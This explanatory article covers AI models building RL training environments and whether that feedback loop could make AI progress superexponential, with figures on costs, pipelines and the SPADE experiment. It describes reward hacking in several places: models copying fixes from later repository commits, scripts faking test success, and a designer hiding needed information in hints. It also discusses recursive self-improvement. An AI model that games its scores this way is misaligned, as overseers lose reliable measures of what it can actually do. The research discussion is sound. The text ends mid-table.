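# AI Systems That Build Their Own Training Environments: Would the Loop Speed Up AI Progress, and How Suddenly?

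## What a training environment is, and the question it raises

A training environment is a setting in which an AI model acts and receives a score, such as a software repository with tests or a working copy of a website. Developers of large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) use these environments in the later part of training, when a model that has already learned from a great deal of text practises tasks such as fixing a bug, building a spreadsheet or finding the cheapest flat on a rental site. Models now write code well enough to help build these environments. This could create a feedback loop in which a better model builds better environments, and those environments train a still better model. Researchers disagree about how much such a loop would speed up AI progress and whether its effect would build up over years or arrive all at once.

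### How a model learns from a score

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine how likely each possible next token is. Developers first set those weights by training the model to predict existing text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts them by trial and error.

Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the research institute Epoch AI, describe how this training currently works. The model gets a task and a set of actions it may take, then attempts the task. A grader, which can be a program that runs tests or a second model that applies a rubric, scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The environment consists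 of the available actions and the files and software that determine what each action does, while a task consists of an instruction and a grader. A copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often has only one. People in the industry use these words loosely, and some call every task an environment.

The model can learn through this procedure without being shown a correct solution, but it has to find one itself, which takes many attempts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run that generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs.

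In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for learning from scores, the model attempts the same task several times and the software compares the attempts. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines an attempt's "advantage" as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Suppose a model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more probable and those of the six failures less so.

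### One task from start to finish

Coding is the clearest example. *SWE-World* (2026) defines a software task by a repository, a commit (the saved state of the code at one moment), a problem statement, and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the problem statement with a bug report that pandas, a Python library for data tables, silently drops something when merging two tables.

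The builder takes the repository as it was at the commit before anyone fixed the bug and puts it in a container, a sealed-off copy of a small computer. The model can act only inside the container. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a training project with about 13,000 such container images, the model has three tools, for running commands, editing files and submitting. A typical rollout on a bug like this takes 15 to 50 actions. The model reads the report, searches the code, perhaps writes a script to reproduce the fault, changes a few lines, and submits.

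Then the grader runs the tests. Some failed before the change and should now pass. Others passed before and should still pass, which catches a "fix" that breaks something else. The score is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. Builders commonly hide the scoring tests from the model, because a model that can read them can write code that satisfies only those tests. The software repeats the exercise from the same starting point, 8 to 16 times in the *Hitchhiker's Guide* example, and compares the results.

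Even this simple design has a well-known flaw. If the builder leaves later commits in the repository's history, the model can look up the real fix and copy it. The tests pass, the model scores 1, and the training update strengthens its habit of looking things up in the history. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality.

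### Why the difficulty has to fit the model

Now suppose the model fails all eight times. Every score is 0 and so is the average, so every advantage is 0 and the weights do not change. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed. Under this method, the model therefore learns nothing from a task with a pass rate of 0% or 100%, although the developer has paid for every rollout.

Xia and colleagues give the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure. For a pass rate *p* and a group of *G* rollouts it is

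1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

which is zero at both extremes and highest at 50%. With eight rollouts, a task that the model passes half the time yields a usable group 99% of the time. At a pass rate of 10% the figure falls to 57%, and at 2% to 15%. More rollouts help: 64 attempts at the 2% task give a mixed group about 73% of the time, at eight times the cost. This fits what practitioners told Barber and Denain. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

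The rule comes from comparing attempts with their own group's average, so it doesn't always hold. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the average with a fixed reference, so that every failure counts as −1 and every success as +1. Groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds then still change the weights. But the expected update from an all-fail group depends on how much a small change in the weights would alter the chance of success. If the task is impossible, for example because the instruction leaves out a necessary detail, no change in the weights alters that chance and the model still learns nothing useful.

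Difficulty therefore depends on both the task and the model. A bug that stumps one generation of models may be routine for the next, which then learns little from the environment that trained its predecessor. Because developers need a continuing supply of new tasks near the limit of what the current model can do, and each task costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, there is interest in having models make them.

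### The environment loop

The loop, which people in the field often call a flywheel, has four steps.

1. A model helps to build training environments: it writes the software, the instructions, the graders, or all of these.
2. The developer trains a successor on them.
3. The successor is more capable, and some of that extra capability carries over to the work of building environments.
4. The successor builds environments that are better, cheaper or more numerous than the last batch, and the developer uses them to train the model after it.

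The third step is easy to overlook. Practice at fixing bugs makes a model better at fixing bugs, but it may or may not make the model better at judging what is worth practising or at spotting a grader that a clever model could fool. The loop closes only if some of these skills improve too.

The share of the building that the model does also makes a large difference. At one end, an engineer decides what the model should learn and uses an AI tool to write the code for an imitation website or to draft tests. In the middle, a model produces the whole package, and people accept it, reject it or send it back. At the far end, AI builds and approves the package alone, and no person looks at individual tasks before training starts.

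Human checking limits how much a model can speed up task creation. Suppose a good task takes ten hours of skilled work, including one hour of checking. A model that does everything except the checking multiplies each person's output by ten, and a far more capable model does no better if the check still takes a person an hour. To raise output further, the model has to shorten the human check or replace it. If the model replaces the check, people may not notice when it approves a broken grader.

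### Exponential and superexponential growth

The claim that AI progress might "speed up" is ambiguous without a measure of progress. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of time-horizon measurements.

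The horizon depends heavily on the kind of task and the success rate. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that this was about 20 times the horizon on METR's own tasks, and thought the 90% horizon on the same software tasks was much shorter than the 50% horizon.

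Growth is exponential when each doubling takes the same time, and superexponential when each takes less time than the one before. In the table, both start with a horizon of one hour and a first doubling that takes six months. In the superexponential case, each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The numbers are illustrative and are not a forecast.

| Time horizon reached | Exponential: months for this doubling (total) | Superexponential: months for this doubling (total) |
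|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 (6) | 6.0 (6.0) |
| 4 hours | 6 (12) | 4.8 (10.8) |
| 8 hours | 6 (18) | 3.8 (14.6) |
| 16 hours | 6 (24) | 3.1 (17.7) |
| 32 hours | 6 (30) | 2.5 (20.2) |
| 64 hours | 6 (36) | 2.0 (22.1) |

The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first year, especially with noisy measurements, but they later diverge widely. The shrinking doubling times add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months, so the superexponential curve passes every finite value by month 30, when the exponential one has reached 32 hours. In practice the pattern would break before then. Some superexponential curves stay finite at every date. If the doublings take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, with the nth taking 6/n months, they keep getting shorter, but their sum has no upper limit.

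If a new technique cut the doubling time from six months to four and it then stayed at four, progress would be faster but still exponential, so it would no longer be accelerating in the sense that matters here. A superexponential curve would not by itself show that the environment loop was at work. Greenblatt believes that horizons on easily checked software tasks already grow superexponentially for a different reason: a model that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling is easier than the last.

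### Where the question was put

OpenAI raised the idea publicly when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Sébastien Bubeck, one of its researchers, told viewers that the company had used an earlier model, o3, to write a curriculum of synthetic data for the new one. He said this "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", according to *When AI starts writing itself*, a Transformer article on automated AI research. The remark is thin evidence because a curriculum of generated text is not the same as an environment with a grader, Bubeck gave no figure for how much the data had contributed, and he was speaking at a product launch. But it does establish that a leading developer was already using one model to prepare training material for the next, and that it saw the practice as the start of a loop.

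A few weeks later, on 3 September 2025, Greenblatt stated the question in the form people still debate. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he responded to the argument that AI companies had so far trained on poor environments, and that capabilities would jump above the trend once they had good ones. Greenblatt expected better environments to drive a substantial part of progress, but he thought the existing trend already reflected a steady stream of such improvements. One version of the argument held that AIs would soon cross a critical threshold and build high-quality environments for themselves. He saw no particular reason to expect such a threshold, especially within a year, because models would be helping people build mediocre environments well before they could build good ones mostly alone. He guessed in a footnote that models might need an 80% time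 horizon of at least 24 hours to build good environments mostly alone.

However, Greenblatt wrote that the loop could cause superexponential progress by the same sort of mechanism as automating AI research. The Transformer article explains that mechanism, drawing on Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit. Skilled researchers are scarce, and Davidson counts perhaps only "double digits" of people behind the biggest innovations. If an AI system matched them, thousands or millions of copies could run and design a better system, which would do the next round of research better still. Environment-building is a narrower case, in which better models can do some of the work that produces their successors. Greenblatt still did not expect the effect to show up much in overall progress, and if it did, he expected it to grow gradually. He had seen little sign of it in the preceding year, though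 he said it was hard to tell.

A reader of the post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, asked how something could cause superexponential progress and yet hardly show up. The reader argued that building environments is already a central part of AI research and, together with other data work, might make up a third of it. Both statements can hold if Greenblatt meant only that the strong outcome was possible but unlikely, or if the loop is real but too weak to stand out among everything else that drives progress. The post does not make clear which he meant. Another commenter said the answer could vary with the kind of environment, since Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system, might already be good enough to generate video-game environments for less than an hour of a developer's time costs.

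In the 2026 post, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He remained unsure whether current models are suited to building environments, because it is not very easy to check whether an environment is sound, and because nobody knows how much harm it does if a fair share of them are badly flawed.

The first question is whether a model's skill at building environments feeds back into capability strongly enough to keep raising the rate of progress, or would only raise it once, or would merely supply the effort needed to maintain the existing trend. The second is whether a self-reinforcing effect, if there is one, would grow gradually as models take over more of the work, or stay negligible until they reach some level of skill and then appear within one or two model generations. Answering one question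 does not settle the other, because a self-reinforcing loop could build up smoothly for years, and a sudden improvement in environments could lift capabilities only once.

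## How environments are made, and which steps models already do

Builders of training environments choose a skill, find source material, build the setting, write tasks and graders, calibrate the difficulty, test for reward hacking and approve the result, often going back a step or two. Models now do much of the work in the middle steps, especially in coding. People still set the direction, and the final checks are the hardest part to scale.

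### From a skill to a working setting

The choice of skill is largely commercial. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs look for work that is valuable and easy to measure, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and other office tasks. Choosing a skill also requires knowing roughly where current models start to fail. A researcher they interviewed thought that heavy users of AI coding tools might judge this better than AI researchers.

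Models can extend a list that people have started. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model turn 100 popular domain names into 1,000 app scenarios, which became the basis of a pipeline called Agent World Model. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a more cautious approach for the semiconductor industry, starting from real work scenarios reviewed by experts. Agent World Model's long list provided variety, but it was not tailored to the weaknesses of the model being trained.

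Coding has by far the best source material. Public repositories hold millions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, often with a description of the problem and tests for the fix, but most are unusable. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the SWE-rebench project got 21,336 tasks from 450,000 pull requests, or under 5%. A request had to describe its problem properly, change more than one file and include tests, and the resulting environment had to run. Private repositories are also valuable as source material, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups for theirs.

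Other fields have no such archive, so developers hire experts or work with the companies that own the software. Models can gather some material themselves. In *Agent-World* (2026), agents collect web data on a topic and turn it into a database. One pass often produces a small, simple database, so the pipeline runs a research agent several more times to enlarge it.

A model can also invent the material. In the SWE-smith project, a model installs a working repository and then breaks it, for example by slipping a subtle error into a function or undoing an old fix. This makes it easy to produce many tasks, but the bugs are less varied than real ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, found that the bugs were heavily skewed towards simple logic errors. They also trained the same model by the same procedure on two datasets. It scored 54.6% on a standard coding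 test after training on SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks, and 54.8% after training on the 2,400 real tasks in SWE-Gym. Zhao and colleagues conclude that real material is better. They were presenting a real-material dataset of their own, and the two sets differ in other ways too, but the result is at least a reason not to judge a dataset by its number of tasks.

Even in coding, people used to build the setting by hand. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that they did this for every environment in SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, two of the best-known collections. The work is difficult because each old project needs its own combination of software versions, and the instructions may be missing or out of date. The paper's tool, RepoLaunch, uses one agent to install software until the repository's tests run, and a second to run the tests and send any failures back to the first. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) describes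 a similar system with four agents, which saves working configurations and reuses them for neighbouring versions of the same project. This step suits automation because a failed installation usually produces an error message that the agent can act on.

Copied websites are harder to check, because a page can load perfectly and still behave wrongly. Kourabi and Patel report that environment companies hire overseas developers to rebuild the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that vendors let an AI write the site with little checking. The researcher thought this had left many useless environments on the market.

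### Tasks, graders and the final check

Contractors write the tasks for professional work, with finance staff writing those for finance and doctors those for medicine. They often also write the expected solution and the scoring criteria. Models mostly produce tasks by rewording existing material, such as a pull request, or by working backwards from a database whose contents they can see. In *Micius-Flash*, the task writer sees the environment's information, while the model attempting the task gets only the objective and some of the conditions.

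A common failure is a mismatch between the instruction and the grader. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large open collection called OpenSWE, gives an example in which the bug report requires checking a commit's full identifier, or hash, but the test uses its first seven characters. The paper classes that task as unsolvable. In another example, the bug report names the file and the exact string to change, so there is nothing to work out.

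In coding, the tests in a pull request often serve as the grader, and an agent can write more if they check too little. Pipelines then run the tests on the code before and after the real fix. This check is easy to run and needs no human judgement, but it shows only that the grader rejects the original code and accepts one correct solution. The grader could still reject a different correct solution or accept a bad one. Outside coding, graders often rely on rubrics, and Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most of these. A few companies were trying to have models write them, but the labs were mainly buying human work.

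Calibrating difficulty is the most mechanical step, because it consists of running a model on each task and counting successes. It is also expensive. Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7 attempt each OpenSWE task four times and kept the attempts from tasks it solved once or twice, which left about 9,000 of the 45,320 environments. Building the full set had cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. Sampling and selection cost another $576,000, which brought the total to about $163 for each environment kept.

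A task with a pass rate of zero may be hard or broken, and counting successes can't show which. One founder dealt with this by having another person solve the task blind. Fu and colleagues could rely on counting GLM-4.7's successes because they used those attempts as examples for other models to copy, but a developer running RL has to count successes by the model being trained.

Another founder said that testing for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Pipelines handle the known tricks well enough, but a trick that no one has thought of can get past all of the following checks. Zhao and colleagues' environments run a script at the start that deletes every trace of later commits. Fu and colleagues have an agent inspect passing results for scripts that report success without running the tests. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model judge looks for leaked answers and weak tests, then repairs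 the task or discards it.

Approval is the step most limited by human time. A founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling was the "number one bottleneck", and that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Buyers also have to worry that contractors are secretly using a language model to do the job. Automated approval combines the before-and-after test with a model's opinion, and it works fairly well on coding tasks. Four senior PhD students audited 100 of the tasks that Zhao and colleagues' pipeline had approved and judged 94 valid. At that rate, about 6,000 of its 100,000 tasks would be faulty, but because the sample was small, the true share of faulty tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

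Validity is also the easiest property to check. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds well-established methods for testing whether an environment is correct, but much less work on whether a collection of environments is diverse, complex enough or realistic. It is therefore far easier for a pipeline to confirm that an environment runs than to confirm that it is worth training on.

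### What environments cost

The best public prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, and from Kourabi and Patel's article of the same winter.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
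| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The copied website often costs less than the tasks. If a $20,000 copy supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each, while the 200 tasks together cost between $40,000 and $400,000. Developers can also reuse the copy for later models. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these sites. At the usual price, about 200 would cost a few million dollars.

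Total spending is much larger, though still small compared with the cost of computing. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compared this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. They also expected the market to look quite different within a year, so these prices may soon be out of date.

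In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argued that companies can already afford a great deal of human effort per environment, although hiring and organising the people needed takes time. He calculated that $1 billion would pay for 10 million environments at $100 each (about an hour of a decent software engineer's time), 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. He added that engineers would usually make environments in batches, so a lot of work on one design could serve many similar environments.

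At OpenSWE's $163 per retained environment, the same billion dollars would in theory buy about 6 million environments. Public code would probably run out before the money did. Zhao and colleagues started with 6 million pull requests from Python projects and ended with 100,000 tasks. Cheaper labour, human or artificial, does not remove that limit unless models can also create good source material.

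### Three automated pipelines

An environment generator is a model or pipeline that writes training environments. Agent World Model, Scale-SWE and DeepSeek-V3.2 use fixed generators, which do not learn from how well their environments train a model.

Agent World Model builds the most from scratch. After generating its 1,000 scenarios, it writes ten tasks for each that a user of that app might want done. It then designs the software, using the tasks as a list of requirements. It creates a database with the tables the tasks need and fills it with invented records. Next it lists the tools an agent should have, such as ones for searching orders or changing a booking, and writes the code that lets each tool read or alter the database. Finally, it writes a checker for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt. At each stage the pipeline runs the new code and, if it crashes,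 gives the error message back to the model, up to five times.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 for all this and paid about $57 per 100 environments. The average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code. More than 85% of the components ran at the first attempt, but when two models reviewed a sample of 100 environments, one found bugs in 74 and the other in 83. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs, but the reviewers judged that others blocked between 11% and 14% of tasks.

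Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced environment code that ran 99% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5 and 77% for Qwen3.5, an openly available model. But reviewers found bugs in 89% of Claude's environments, a slightly smaller share of GPT-5's, and all of Qwen3.5's. Better models seem to eliminate crashes sooner than bugs that don't stop the code from running. The comparison did not measure how much a model learned from each set of environments, which is what matters for the environment loop.

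Wang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen3 models by RL on 526 of the environments. GPT-5 graded each attempt using both the database comparison and a record of the attempt, which worked better than code or a model's judgement alone. They tested the trained models on three benchmarks that the environments did not imitate. The middle-sized model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on a test of calling software functions, from 26.4% to 33.5% on customer-service conversations, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on tasks using real online services. When the same model was instead trained in environments that GPT-5 simulated message by message, without a database, it scored 52.5 on the function-calling test, slightly below its starting score.

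These are real gains on unfamiliar tests, but most of the improvement in function calling came on easy problems. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 27 points on problems that needed few calls, but only one point on the hardest group. It also got worse at recognising when no tool was suitable, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because their scoring rule always rewarded using a tool. About a quarter of the tasks were never solved during training. They take this as a sign that those tasks were difficult, but given the number of blocked tasks, some must be broken.

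Scale-SWE, the pipeline of Zhao and colleagues, starts from real code and uses three agents to build environments. A model first cuts 6 million pull requests to about 1 million by discarding trivial changes. The environment builder agent then installs the project in a container. To save money, it does this for at most ten pull requests per repository, and the pipeline tries the rest in the nearest existing container. The test creator agent writes and runs tests, revising them until they fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. The problem writer agent drafts a bug report that describes the symptoms without revealing the solution.

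The problem writer sees the tests as well as the fix, because a test may call a function that doesn't exist yet and whose name no solver could guess. If the original description is missing or vague, the problem writer's instructions are to "hallucinate the likely error message" from the code change, so a task with a real repository and a real fix can have a synthetic problem description.

To test the data, Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 25,000 of the tasks five times each, then trained a smaller Qwen3 model to imitate the 71,498 successful attempts, without RL. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python problems from real projects, rose from 22% to 64%, still below DeepSeek-V3.2's 73%. The same procedure with either of the older datasets raised the score to about 55%, so most of the gain came from imitation in general, and Scale-SWE's advantage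 over those datasets was about nine points.

The third pipeline supplied training tasks for a model near the frontier of its time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that it generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for RL. The 1,827 wholly synthetic environments supported 4,417 tasks, about 5% of the prompts. Another 24,667 were coding tasks that DeepSeek extracted from GitHub. So models invented the whole environment for only a small share of the prompts, even though the project advertised large-scale synthesis.

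For tasks involving reasoning or tools, DeepSeek scored the final outcome by fixed rules and penalised excessive length. For general requests, a model scored each response using a rubric specific to the prompt. DeepSeek says the synthetic data substantially improved the model's ability to generalise. But it had also redesigned part of the model and raised the budget for this stage of training to more than 10% of the pre-training budget, so readers cannot tell from the headline scores how much the environments contributed. Wang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek released neither the pipeline nor the environments, which makes the claim hard to check.

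Agent World Model and Scale-SWE both used a strong model to help train much weaker ones. GPT-5 built environments for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in the first, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied solutions in the second. These results show that a strong model can pass ability to a weaker one through generated environments. The loop is harder, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to prepare the training.

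### What a larger supply buys

Agent World Model also includes a small test of how the number of environments affects training. Training on only 10 environments made the smallest model substantially worse, probably because it overfit to them. Training on 100 improved it a good deal, and training on 526 improved it further.

RLVE, a project on environments with automatic checkers, also tested whether variety helps, by training models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, which makes the comparison cleaner. Models trained on larger sets did better on 50 environments that none of them had trained on. People engineered these environments, so the result is evidence that variety helps, but not that models can supply it.

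Fu and colleagues found diminishing returns from more training. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal gain required multiplying that amount by about the same factor. They saw no sign of a ceiling within their budget. Replacing SWE-rebench's data with theirs raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 50.2% to 62.4%, but a 72-billion-parameter model's only from 63.4% to 66.0%. Mixing the two datasets raised the larger model's score by another two points and lowered the smaller one's by a point. If this pattern holds, progress would slow if the supply of environments grew only at a steady rate. To accelerate progress, the loop would have to make the supply grow very quickly or keep improving the environments' quality.

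### What developers have disclosed

By 2026, automated environment-building was a regular part of some developers' training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) states this most clearly, saying that the model's post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" and that all substantive changes were in the data pipeline. DeepSeek built large automated systems for making data and environments, then increased the number of tasks and rollouts. The environments may not account for the new model's better scores, because the architecture and pre-training also changed. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

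*IQuest-Q1* describes separate pipelines for general, reasoning and coding tasks, drawing on public tool directories, scientific documents and pull requests. *Micius-Flash* reports that its semiconductor pipeline also generated effective data when tried on game development. Much less is public about the methods of the largest Western companies. Kourabi and Patel's informed guess was that these companies were running automated coding pipelines like SWE-rebench's, combined with synthetic bugs. Fu and colleagues complain that industrial pipelines in general are opaque.

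The public example closest to a complete cycle is a demonstration by NVIDIA, which sells the chips and publishes the training software involved. An engineer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT 5.5, to create an environment in which a model counts stars of different colours in an image. Codex wrote the environment, and the engineer then gave it five hours to train a small image-reading model on the task. The model's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%.

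The prompt named the skill and pointed Codex to an existing environment, about clicking on circles, as an example to follow, although NVIDIA describes the new environment as made from scratch. Counting stars is also an unusually easy case, because the program that draws the picture already contains the answer. The prompt asked for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies correct answers, rather than RL. The score measures the task the model had practised, so it is not evidence of a broader gain. The demonstration does show that an agent can handle the engineering from an empty machine to a trained model. NVIDIA leaves the goals, the review of milestones and the final decision to the researcher.

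## Experiments in which a model designs its own environments

An environment generator is adaptive if it learns during training, so that the environments change along with the model practising in them. Several academic teams built such generators in 2026, and their experiments are the nearest thing to a small-scale test of the environment loop. The results are fairly good evidence that adaptive environments work better than fixed ones, but much weaker evidence that a model designs better environments as it improves, which the loop depends on.

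### From board games to generated levels

AlphaZero (2017), DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the difficulty rose with its skill. The rules of each game determined the winner, so grading was always correct and took almost no compute. A language model that designs environments has to find the right difficulty and write a working grader itself. AlphaZero's training also did not teach it to design games.

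POET (2019) evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker together with the controllers that learned to cross them, and tried successful controllers on other courses. PAIRED (2020) trained an adversary to design levels for a learner. An adversary rewarded whenever the learner fails will soon produce impossible levels, so PAIRED trained two learners and rewarded the adversary for the gap between their scores. Both learners fail on an impossible level, so there is no gap. The gap estimates regret, which is how far a learner's score falls short of the best possible score.

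Both systems searched for levels by varying settings that people had defined in advance, such as the shape of the ground or the layout of a maze. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPADE* that a language model can escape this restriction by writing the environment as a program.

Many earlier language-model systems generated only single questions. In R-Zero (2025), one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes problems and another, the Solver, answers them. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's repeated answers disagree. This is an easy way to find problems of medium difficulty, but disagreement measures uncertainty rather than correctness. Each problem also ends after one answer, so the model never acts on a database or recovers from a mistake.

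### How SPADE rewards the designer

SPADE, published in August 2026, uses a single language model both to design environments and to solve them. The model writes each environment as a Python program, usually about 320 lines long, that tracks a hidden state, responds to each action and scores the result. The designer and solver share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions.

Late in one run, for example, the designer turned a physics problem it was given, about heating and expanding a gas, into a simulated laboratory. The solver is given a sealed chamber and can heat the gas, let it expand, cool it or take measurements.

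One cycle of training goes as follows.

1. The designer receives a document drawn at random from 15,000 maths and science texts, along with some of its past environments on which hints helped a lot. It writes a new program.
2. Software runs the program briefly and discards it if it crashes.
3. The designer, which can see the code, writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint may explain the key idea but not give the answer.
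4. The solver, which cannot see the code, plays 16 times without the hint and 16 times with it.
5. The unaided attempts train the solver through GRPO. The gap between the two average scores helps to train the designer. Both updates change the same weights.

The designer replaces the whole set of 24 environments every four training steps.

Pass rates alone cannot separate hard tasks from broken ones. The hint helps to do so because a good hint can help a model solve a hard task but not a broken one. The table shows this with made-up scores, and its last column applies the reward settings that Liu and colleagues used.

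| Environment | Score without hint | Score with hint | Gap | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Solved half the time | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Impossible | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Rewarding the designer for the gap favours environments that are hard but solvable. If it were rewarded for the solver's failures, it would choose impossible environments, and if it were rewarded for successes, it would choose ones the solver had already mastered.

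In the actual runs, the gap supplied only 40% of the reward, and any gap of 0.15 or more earned that part in full. The other 60% depended on how often the solver succeeded without help. The designer earned all of that part if the success rate was between 40% and 60%, and less the further the rate fell outside that range. This is why the environment solved half the time scores highest. Most of the reward came from a difficulty target that people had chosen, close to the 50% pass rate at which GRPO most often gets a usable group of attempts.

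Because the designer writes both the environment and the hint, it could game the reward by leaving information the solver needs out of the environment and putting it in the hint, which would widen the gap. In one published example, a hint raised the average score from 0 to 1, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hint almost gave away the required pattern of actions. The difficulty target limits what the designer can gain this way, since an environment that the solver never solves without the hint earns nothing from the larger part of the reward.

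Liu and colleagues also prove a result about an idealised version of this game. At any stable point, where neither role can gain by changing its behaviour, the solver does as well on every valid environment as that model can within a fixed training budget. The proof assumes that a hint always lifts the solver to its best possible score. In practice, the measured gap was negative for long stretches with the two smaller models, so hints were often useless or misleading. The theorem describes a ceiling set by the model and its training budget, so it gives no reason to expect unlimited growth.

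### What adapting the environments added

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 400 steps each and tested them on eight benchmarks that the designer had never seen. The benchmarks were two maths competitions, a set of hard science questions, a coding test, and four categories of automatically generated puzzles. The table gives the average scores.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model | 30B model |
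|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed set that the same model wrote beforehand | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE's 400 hand-engineered environments | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

SPADE improved on the untrained models by 5.2, 5.7 and 8.1 points. At 30B, it scored 5.3 points higher than RLVE, the stronger of the two alternatives. RLVE is a strong baseline because it adjusts the difficulty of each environment during training, although the set of environments stays the same.

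Most of the gain at 30B came from the puzzles, which are the tests most like the games the designer writes. Scores rose by an average of 13.2 points on the four puzzle categories and 2.9 on the other four tests. The gains did transfer to science, which rose by 5.4 points, and coding, which rose by 4.1, but competition maths improved by only about one point. At 4B and 8B, RLVE did better than SPADE on both maths tests.

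SPADE's advantage over RLVE grew from 1.6 points at 4B to 5.3 at 30B. If the advantage kept growing with model size, it would matter a great deal for the loop. But about a third of the growth between 8B and 30B came from RLVE doing worse at 30B, where it lowered the maths scores. The models also differed in more than size, since the 8B model reasoned at length before answering, while the other two were ordinary instruction-following models.

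The tool-use experiments show no such trend. Here the designer writes simulated services, such as a bank or a help desk, with several tools and a series of user requests. Average gains across three benchmarks were 7.7 points at 4B, 6.2 at 8B and 7.7 at 30B. The 30B model improved by 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, whose multi-step tasks closely resemble the generated ones, by 5.7 on a test of calling functions over several turns, and by 3.6 on customer-service conversations. Liu and colleagues compared these results with scores reprinted from other teams, which used different training data and test procedures. The results therefore show that the environments were useful, but not that adapting them caused the gains.

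For the games, they trained several cut-down versions of the 30B system and took the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from each run.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Cheaper designer reward without hints | 55.9 |
| Two skills to practise instead of six | 53.7 |
| No source documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
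| No training at all | 50.2 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

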